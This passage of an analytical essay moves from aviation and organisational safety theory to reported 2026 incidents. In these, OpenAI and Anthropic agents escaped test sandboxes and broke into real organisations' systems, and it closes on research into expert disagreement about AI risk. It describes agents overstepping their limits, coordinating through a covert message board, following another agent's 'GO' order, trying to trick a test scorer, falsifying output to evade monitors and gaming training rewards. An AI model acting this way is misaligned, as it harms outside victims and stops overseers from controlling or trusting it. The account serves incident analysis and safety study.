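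Barkett and colleagues trace the design to competition with Airbus, which had announced the A320neo. Boeing could respond faster and more cheaply by modifying the 737 than by designing a new aircraft, and airlines would avoid paying for simulator training for their pilots. But the new version's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to do this repeatedly, and the pilots could not override it.

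Boeing meant its MCAS software to act only in rare situations, when the nose was pointing steeply upwards. During development, Boeing gave the software more power over the aircraft and made it rely on a single sensor. It assessed each change and found it acceptable. But a faulty sensor matters more when the software has more power, so one change could make the assessment of another out of date.

The FAA might have noticed this, but Boeing employees acting as the FAA's representatives did much of the safety analysis and certification. Congressional investigators also found that when the FAA's own engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them.

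Regulators have good reasons to delegate. A manufacturer's engineers usually know its aircraft better than anyone else, and the FAA had worked with Boeing successfully for decades. One aircraft's failure does not show that delegation usually goes wrong. But it does make a second check less valuable. Suppose a manufacturer misses one serious flaw in ten, and an independent reviewer would miss one in ten of the flaws that remain. Together they would miss 1 per cent. If the regulator reviews only a fifth of the work and accepts the rest, they miss 8.2 per cent:

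0.1 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.082

Passengers could not know this, because the aircraft would have the same certificate either way. Barkett and colleagues see a similar weakness in AI companies' assessments of their own models.

They also write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks but that commercial pressure overrode their concerns. If so, some people at Boeing had already seen the danger and needed the FAA's power to stop the project.

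### Are some accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that better checks cannot make every system safe, because accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody expected and operators cannot readily understand. In a tightly coupled system, each failure quickly causes the next, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow considered nuclear power stations both complex and tightly coupled. He considered universities complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department rarely disrupts the others.

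The number of ways parts can fail together makes his argument plausible. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 166 million groups of three. Engineers cannot test how the machine would respond to the failure of each pair or group, so they may learn that a combination is dangerous only when it causes an accident.

Perrow used "normal" to mean that such accidents are built into the system, even if they seldom happen. *Book Review*, a guide to his terms, includes the remark, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He accepted that most accidents in risky systems come from one major, preventable failure. The 737 MAX crashes look more like this kind, since engineers have long known the danger of relying on one sensor. Perrow later said that the 2008 financial crisis was not a normal accident, because he believed leading financiers had understood the risks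 they were taking.

The psychologist Nick Pidgeon, who updated Turner's book after Turner's death, objected that complexity and coupling are hard to use in analysis and may not be separate qualities. Three Mile Island is also an awkward example for Perrow, although it prompted his theory. The operators were baffled by what was happening, but if the same events had already occurred in Ohio and Switzerland, somebody could have warned them. Turner's account of knowledge that never reached the right people fits this better than the idea that nobody could have known.

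Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to run complex, tightly coupled systems safely, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations. People in them constantly look for small faults, train hard, and let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. A seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* once reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. Officers sent airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and they commended the seaman at a ceremony the next day.

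These theories disagree about whether people can notice a loss of control in time. Perrow would expect people to fail in the most dangerous systems, because each fault looks minor until several combine, and then events move too fast. He therefore wanted to redesign some of these systems and abandon others, including nuclear power. Turner would expect people to have years to notice, but those who share the accepted beliefs to miss the signs, so an outsider might have a better chance. The Berkeley researchers would expect insiders to notice too if they treat every small fault as a possible symptom of something worse.

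A good safety record cannot settle the dispute, because Perrow also expects accidents to be rare. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan instead looked for near misses in the American nuclear arsenal, which had never produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and found enough of them to side mainly with Perrow. The other side could reply that people or safeguards had stopped every one.

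The Berkeley researchers' findings are harder to apply to a system that many organisations share. The officers on the *Carl Vinson* could send planes elsewhere, which gave them some of the slack that a tightly coupled system lacks, and they had authority over everyone on the deck. Nobody had that authority over the banks, and few people wanted the job of watching them all. At the British Academy's second meeting, in December 2009, participants discussed a regular summary of the dangers that different parts of the government had spotted, but Besley and Hennessy reported that nobody volunteered to lead it.

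## How AI developers noticed, explained and acted on loss-of-control incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face spent about a day investigating the same break-in without knowing it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, had announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is an AI model that carries out a series of actions by itself, such as running programs and searching the web. On 19 July, OpenAI noticed unusual activity in its own network. Its investigators soon found login credentials for Hugging Face and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because of the attack, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

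OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

### What OpenAI saw before the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

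OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file left a note for other agents in software they all shared. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the software became a message board that OpenAI had not planned. By 26 May, agents had also used the software to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both uses at about that time.

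OpenAI's technical report describes two further warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff traced it to agents that were using the message board and moving around the network during an ExploitGym test. They advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared software, and the next day investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the software offline, cancelled the agents' access and blocked the flaw they had used. It resumed testing on 7 July.

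By the end of 8 July, agents had built a new message board and were back on the internet. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They then turned back to OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

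When OpenAI made its repair in early July, it treated the problem as a flaw in one piece of software. Rebuilding that software cleared the message board as a side effect, and the leaders handling the incident did not realise what the agents' messages to one another meant. The repair restored OpenAI's control of the software, but the agents still looked for a workaround whenever they were stuck.

OpenAI also had a program that reads the reasoning that agents write down as they work and flags anything dangerous, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the program's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, and staff who received an alert on 27 June let the test continue. Agents can also tamper with the evidence a monitor relies on.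 METR found small-scale falsification of output in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, where agents had been trying out ways to disguise their actions.

On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of the early warnings "could have" prompted an earlier response, and in its blog post that they "should have". Only the second wording is an admission of a recognition failure, because it implies that the evidence was good enough at the time.

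### What Anthropic found in its own records

On 21 July, OpenAI said its agents were the attackers, and two days later Anthropic began searching its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests, starting in April. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but it did.

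Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this had happened. Until then it had generally checked only a sample of transcripts. Someone who read 1,000 of these transcripts at random would have had a 4 per cent chance of seeing one of the six, and would have had to read more than 15,000 to have an even chance. Spot checks were therefore unlikely to reveal the problem, but testing whether the supposedly sealed environment could reach the internet would have revealed it before Claude started.

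The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the breaches either. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar doubted that the company's own systems would ever have caught them. The doubt is reasonable, since Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement, though it did so before any victim had complained.

In five of the six runs, Claude eventually concluded in its written reasoning that its target was real. Anthropic already had this evidence in its files but had not read it, whereas OpenAI's staff had looked at theirs and judged it less serious than it was. Better monitoring would help developers notice such evidence, but to judge its seriousness correctly and respond, they also need somebody who understands what an alert means and has the authority to act on it.

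### Detection and disclosure

The developers took much longer to notice the break-ins than to tell people about them.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the developer told the victim | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' message board at OpenAI | From 12 May | An OpenAI team, in late May | Late May, though leaders did not grasp its importance in early July | No outside victim | 5 August |
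| Attack on Hugging Face | 10–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's part in it |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Anthropic | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |

Each company contacted victims within four days of learning that its models had broken into somebody else's systems, and told the public within about a week. OpenAI took longer to disclose the warnings it had received. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention the alarm of 27 June. It first described the message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and described the June decision in its report three weeks later. OpenAI made its first statement only days into the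 investigation, so the omission may reflect haste.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Meta also said that one of its models had broken into real systems, and in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, as The Indian Express reports. This run of announcements does not show that agents suddenly became dangerous in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's first breach was three months old when it came to light, and part of the increase in reported incidents came from companies starting to look for them.

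### Faulty settings and faulty training

Anthropic first blamed the test setup. It had misunderstood what Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, had arranged, and neither company knew that the internet connection was open. Anthropic described the breaches as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a fault in the models. (A harness is the software that surrounds a model and lets it act.) It did not blame Irregular, and said it would treat the repairs as its own responsibility.

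Claude reached real systems through an open connection, and treated them as part of the exercise partly because its instructions were false. One fictional target shared its name with a real website. But Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four of its runs after writing that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing harmful software on the real internet would be wrong, then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. It published the software, which ran on 15 real computers. A third model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. These differences suggest that the connection and instructions don't fully explain the models' behaviour, though their tests also differed in other ways.

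A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two faults in the models to the company's explanation, recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task and motivated reasoning. The models seemed to interpret new evidence in whatever way let them go on treating the world as a simulation. The incident at the UK institute supports this change. The institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so a connection left open by mistake cannot explain what the model did there. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

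Misconfiguration explains even less of what happened at OpenAI, whose agents escaped their sandboxes by finding previously unknown flaws. But the missing safeguards did matter. When OpenAI later tested its models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

Both companies also suspect that their training contributed to the incidents. Models are rewarded during training for completing tasks, and can sometimes earn those rewards by cheating. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs behind its research model, and sometimes earned rewards by doing so. Many ExploitGym tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed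 on the message board.

Anthropic tested the effect of such training directly by training a model further on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, more than it had before the extra training. Because only the training differed, this is better evidence of a cause than anything the companies could learn from the incidents themselves. But another AI model simulated the computers under attack, and a result in a simulation cannot show what caused the real breaches.

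### Whether the agents had gone rogue

Some people had warned about uncontrolled agents before any of these breaches. In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argued that three cases from March, all within three weeks, formed a pattern. One agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, while she repeatedly told it to stop. A third, in China, diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

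Three cases are hard to interpret without knowing how many agents were running. If there were a million, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of such a failure in any week, we would expect three failures in three weeks on average. Krueger's title also claims more than Yue's case shows. Her agent ignored instructions, but she was able to stop it by cutting it off. Krueger was right to expect worse, though, as the first of Anthropic's breaches came the following month.

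The attack on Hugging Face better supports his view. Some agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and joined it anyway. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then carried on as if somebody with authority had given permission. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Critics such as Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, object to words like "rogue" because they imply intentions that the agents' behaviour does not establish. A Hugging Face employee who helped to write the company's analysis concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor, who defended existing methods of control in 2025, have since conceded that companies applied basic controls less well than the two had expected. They still do not think people are losing control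 of AI, because the agents were working on tasks set by people, who could intervene.

METR's findings mostly support the point about tasks. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it. The effort was pointless, because many agents already had answers that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. However, OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering passwords and access for the group. An agent that does this is no longer simply doing what somebody asked, even if it began by doing so.

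A system can be out of control without having any aims of its own, as the booksellers' two pricing rules were. OpenAI wanted to keep its agents inside their sandboxes, but from 8 July until at least 19 July it was failing without knowing it. People could intervene, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but only after they had noticed, and even then it took time. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July it found another version still running and shut that down too.

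OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot", meaning a limited failure that people should take as evidence of a larger danger. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, agreed in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last warning people get. The six cases OpenAI disclosed in September suggest that smaller warnings, at least, have continued.

The phrase leaves open what went wrong and who was to blame. Petra Molnar, a lawyer at the Refugee Law Lab at York University, accuses AI companies of "responsibility laundering". She says they describe a system as surprising and hard to control when the harm is spectacular, but call it a tool that somebody misused when the harm is mundane. OpenAI's statement that the warning was for "the world" as well as itself is open to this criticism, because OpenAI had left its own monitors switched off. But in the same post OpenAI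 listed its own failures, including its weak response to early signs.

### Signs of normalised deviance

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a 2025 essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on the blog Embrace The Red, applied Vaughan's idea about the shuttle accidents to AI agents. Rehberger argues that language models do not reliably follow instructions, so other software should check their output before it takes effect. Companies increasingly let models act without such checks, and because nothing usually goes wrong, a temporary shortcut becomes normal practice. He points out that agents had already wiped a company's live database and formatted people's hard drives, and that companies were selling agents while warning customers that those agents might compromise their computers.

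Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused headline-grabbing harm. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. No outside attacker did this in the Hugging Face case, but the agent that obeyed the word "GO" had the same weakness, since it followed an order without knowing whether the sender had the authority to give it.

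Rehberger's argument fits the deleted emails well, because Yue had given an agent access to them and relied on it to ask before acting. It fits the security tests less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic expected their models to attack things, which is why they used sandboxes. They trusted the sandboxes too much instead, and Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence.

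Barkett and colleagues make a broader argument. They identify four conditions that preceded the accidents at NASA, Three Mile Island and Boeing, and argue that AI companies show all four at once:

- pressure to produce
- false reassurance from past success
- structural secrecy
- weakening independent oversight

Much of their evidence is general, such as rivalry between companies and the departure of safety researchers who said that products came before safety. They concede that this evidence would also fit organisations learning under difficult conditions. The incident reports allow a more specific test.

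Structural secrecy is the best-supported explanation. One OpenAI team saw the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July incident did not know what it meant. As at NASA, this could happen without anyone hiding information.

Developers were also falsely reassured. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and believed it worked. Anthropic had been running security tests since February 2025 without discovering a break-in, but one had happened in April, and nobody was monitoring closely enough to notice.

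Anthropic's account also contains some evidence of pressure to produce. By the spring of 2026, the company was creating training tasks faster than its systems could check them. Automatic monitors flagged some faulty tasks, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use. Of the published examples, this most closely resembles NASA's handling of its damaged seals, because people saw a warning and classified it as harmless. It is less clear that pressure explains why OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over its software. OpenAI has not explained the timing, and the tests were meant to make its models safer.

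The fourth condition applies to the investigation as well as to the company. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour, but it set the dates they would cover and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and were unpaid, but accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000. METR said it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, but stood by its conclusions. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong complained that the terms were too restrictive for a truly independent inquiry. METR has since called for deeper investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

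The investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the early warnings. Only OpenAI has explained why its staff let the test continue on 27 June, and it has said very little about it.

The four conditions were present to some degree, but this does not establish that either company had come to accept danger as normal. NASA accepted damage to its seals through repeated reviews over more than four years. At OpenAI, two months passed between the first note on the message board and the attack, and the decision of 27 June was a single judgement by the staff on call. That decision looks more like a failure to pass on a warning than normalisation. Showing normalisation would require records of earlier alarms that staff had investigated and let pass. However, OpenAI says that its models often cheat on tests and that it usually fixes the problem, so its staff may have seen the message board as another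 familiar problem.

A gap in a safeguard can also last a long time without anyone having accepted it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon were off for contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. If nobody at Anthropic knew, the company had failed to check that the filters were running but had not lowered its standards.

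### Recognition or reaction

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work and published long reports about their failures, which they would be unlikely to do if they regarded these dangers as normal. Steps that a company takes before the public finds out are better evidence that it recognised a danger for itself, because almost any company will react once people know that its product has attacked somebody.

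| What the company did | When | What outsiders knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undid three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards | February | Nothing |
| Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and flagged over 10 per cent of those in use | April | Nothing |
| OpenAI took its shared software offline, then resumed testing | 5–7 July | Nothing |
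| Anthropic searched its records and stopped its security tests | 23 July | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| OpenAI paused some training of models intended for release | August | The same, and more detail |
| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Agents from several companies had broken into real systems |

In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. These early steps suggest that AI companies sometimes act before anybody catches them. But Anthropic's models were breaking into other organisations during the same period, because this effort had missed tests run in outside environments. A company that recognises a danger can still overlook some of the places where it occurs. This account of the steps comes from Anthropic's own post, published when the company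 had good reason to appear careful.

The summer pauses were short. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed its security tests and most of the training it had paused, though some high-risk tasks were still waiting for manual review. A short pause may be long enough if the company fixes the fault. Both companies added monitoring before they resumed, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was enough.

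According to the Press Trust of India, on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got round a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. In June, by contrast, the test had continued while agents did something at least as serious. The Associated Press linked the September pause to a different cause, the discovery that agents had probed American government websites over the summer, so it is uncertain how much OpenAI was responding to the 20 September incident. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

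The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests. OpenAI made this decision before the model had harmed anyone outside the company. It may have done so because it had learned to recognise the danger, or because it was under heavy scrutiny and another break-in would have been very expensive. Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena in August. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each motive contributed, and the difference may not matter much to the people its agents might otherwise have harmed.

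Public calls to slow down are weaker evidence. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI all supported slowing the development of the most powerful systems. They give up little by making such a statement until somebody acts on it. Molnar also suspects that companies gain from describing AI as uniquely hard to understand, because that leaves them as the only authorities on its risks. But a chief executive who sincerely wanted to slow down, and feared losing to competitors, would make the same statement.

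OpenAI now also requires staff to pause an activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the staff on call looked for a reason to stop the test and did not find one they thought sufficient. Under the new rule, they would have had to justify letting it continue, but only if somebody had classed the alert as severe.

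## Telling a failure to recognise from a reasonable disagreement

By the autumn of 2026, anyone could read what AI agents had done at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. Ajeya Cotra thought the attack on Hugging Face might be the last warning people get, while Narayanan and Kapoor still did not think people were losing control of AI. When people draw opposite conclusions from the same reports, each side is tempted to blame the other's view on bias. Those who are worried suspect the doubters of protecting their salaries, while the doubters suspect that films about robots have shaped the others' fears.

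In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what people say by attributing a bias to them. He asks whether, and how often, this can make it rational to keep one's own belief when others disagree.

### Finding the error before explaining it

A person's motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false. Suppose an engineer who owns shares in an AI company says that its new model cannot copy itself to outside computers. Her shares are a good reason to check the claim, but they don't affect whether the model can copy itself. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for the similar habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight on to explain how he came to be mistaken.

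Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, describes many of the errors that might lead people to neglect a catastrophe, but ends by warning that anyone who accuses others of a psychological error should first refute their factual errors. If they have made no factual errors, he doubts that the psychology matters.

Bias does matter when people have to take someone's word for something. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is unsafe. The engineer would call it safe 95 per cent of the time if it were safe, and 80 per cent of the time if it were not. After hearing her say that it is safe, the listener should lower the estimate only to about 17 per cent:

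(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

If she would call an unsafe model safe only 10 per cent of the time, the same words should lower the estimate to about 3 per cent. So her bias makes her reassurance nearly worthless, but it doesn't make it evidence of danger, and a listener who discounts her completely should return to the original estimate of 20 per cent.

It is fair to ask why the Coast Guard vice-admiral who called the *Exxon Valdez* spill impossible didn't recognise that he was wrong, because he had access to evidence against his view. The question is much less fair when asked of someone who expects AI to remain controllable for the next fifty years, because nobody has evidence that settles the matter. Even people who are clearly wrong may not be biased, since they may never have seen the evidence or may have made an honest mistake in interpreting it.

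### Biases that exaggerate danger

People tend to say they are less prone to bias than others, so someone who learns about a new bias will probably look for it in their opponents first. But the biases that could keep people from noticing a loss of control can also make them see one that hasn't happened.

One of these is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky cites a 1979 study by Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, who counted the deaths reported in two newspapers. People's errors in estimating how often different causes kill correlated strongly with the coverage (0.85 for one paper and 0.89 for the other). Anthropic found that agents broke into real systems in six of 141,006 runs, and no newspaper reported the other 141,000. Someone who read about AI break-ins all summer might similarly overestimate how often they happen.

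The same tendency can make people complacent. Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in the 1960s, thought they had trouble imagining floods that had never happened and seemed not to worry about losses greater than those from the worst recent flood. Availability can therefore explain both alarm after a summer of break-ins and calm after a quiet decade, but we can't use it to tell which reaction is correct.

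People also see intentions where there are none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, who chased, fought or hid from one another. People who see intentions in triangles will easily see them in a program that writes "I" and explains its plans. This is a good reason to be careful with words like "rogue", but a system can be out of control without having intentions, as the booksellers' software was.

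People who are alarmed about AI have careers and friendships to protect, and developers who are calm about it have share options. These motives don't show that either side's arguments are wrong.

### Whether doubters know less

Another explanation for doubt is that the doubters don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in AI how well they knew various technical terms and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) One term was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those who knew the term well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

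The word "always" makes this a strong claim, and OpenAI's incomplete shutdown of its models in July 2026 has weakened it. But Field's respondents answered before the shutdown.

The gap depends on very few people. Only 23 per cent of respondents knew the term at least fairly well, which is about 26 people if everyone answered, so the 15 per cent is about four people. The group also included people who study AI safety for a living, who made up 9 per cent of the sample, or about ten people. Hardly any of them thought AI could always be turned off: their average answer was 1.29 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If all ten knew the term and none agreed, the four who agreed were among the other 16 who knew it, which is 25 per cent. The gap would then shrink from 26 percentage points to 16, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size in so small a group.

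A correlation also can't show which came first. Learning about oversight may make people worry, but people who already worry are more likely to read about it. People who know what a rising sign is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, yet few would conclude that sceptics need to study it more. The comparison is unfair to safety research, which has experiments behind it, but it shows that knowing a field's vocabulary is weak evidence that the field is right. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so each side could accuse the other of ignorance.

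Field also ran a small experiment to test this explanation more directly. Respondents read a short passage chosen at random, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news story about AI. Their opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but Field could not show that the passages had any effect. If doubt came mainly from a lack of information, one might expect a larger change, though people can learn only a little from a few minutes' reading.

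The sample may not represent AI experts in general. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied. People already interested in safety may have been keener to take part. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field had also attended.

The answers suggest that many doubters did not dismiss the danger. Forty-three per cent thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about those risks. So at least a fifth of respondents held both views.

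### Eight weeks of argument

If ignorance or misunderstanding were the main cause of the disagreement, a long and serious discussion should reduce it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes such a discussion, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours reading, debating online and talking on video calls, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

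They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

| | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the gap stayed so large. The debate explains only part of the small change in the worried group. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after GPT-4's release.

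The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. To see how a crux works, take a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would raise her estimate to 3.37 per cent and a no would lower it to 0.41 per cent, which average out at the 1 per cent she started with:

0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1.0

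One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would change their views. The debate took place three years before the break-ins of 2026, so it can't show how either group would interpret them.

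The two groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. These sceptics accept that people may lose control, but think there are centuries in which to prevent it.

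Rosenberg and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both observations are true, and it is hard to say which is the better guide to a technology with no close precedent.

Group loyalty may also matter. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because people would see a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but they could not rule out conformity. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either position is. It does make ignorance a poor explanation for the disagreement among people who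 have studied the question.

### What the two sides argue about

A much larger comparison points to the same conclusion. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, and a third compared the two versions and produced a final one. Two human reviewers checked 200 chains and had no reservations about 196.

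The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for where the arguments contradicted each other. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were settled. If people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often, the two columns below would match.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
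|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 29% | 40% |
| What will happen | 11% | 26% |
| What is already true | 39% | 19% |
| What is good or bad | 17% | 11% |
| What a word means | 5% | 4% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy illustrate the pattern. LeCun argues that AI will improve gradually, that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, and that each person's AI assistant will block attacks by other AIs. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superhuman AI to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, and that people would get no second chance after a failure. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious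 failure.

Some guests explained their opponents' views by bias. Six pessimists argued that complacency and denial were delaying work on safety, because people had never experienced an AI catastrophe and researchers avoided unsettling conclusions. Among the optimists, two blamed a century of stories about robot takeovers, one thought clever men feared losing their status to a cleverer machine, and one compared belief in AI doom to a religion. These arguments make up 6 of the 115 pessimistic chains that Koçak and colleagues list and 4 of the 101 optimistic ones, or about one in twenty on each side. Most guests gave reasons about AI itself, which opponents can answer without accusing anyone of bias.

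This doesn't prove that the guests were unbiased. Someone who wants AI to be safe will offer arguments about gradual progress, but so might someone who has weighed the evidence fairly, and the researchers studied only what people said. Podcast guests are also not a random sample of experts. Still, research can narrow disagreements about causes, and we will eventually see which forecasts were right. Koçak and colleagues worry that these disputes could nonetheless become conflicts of identity, which is more likely if each side keeps attributing the other's views to bias.

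### How likely is likely enough

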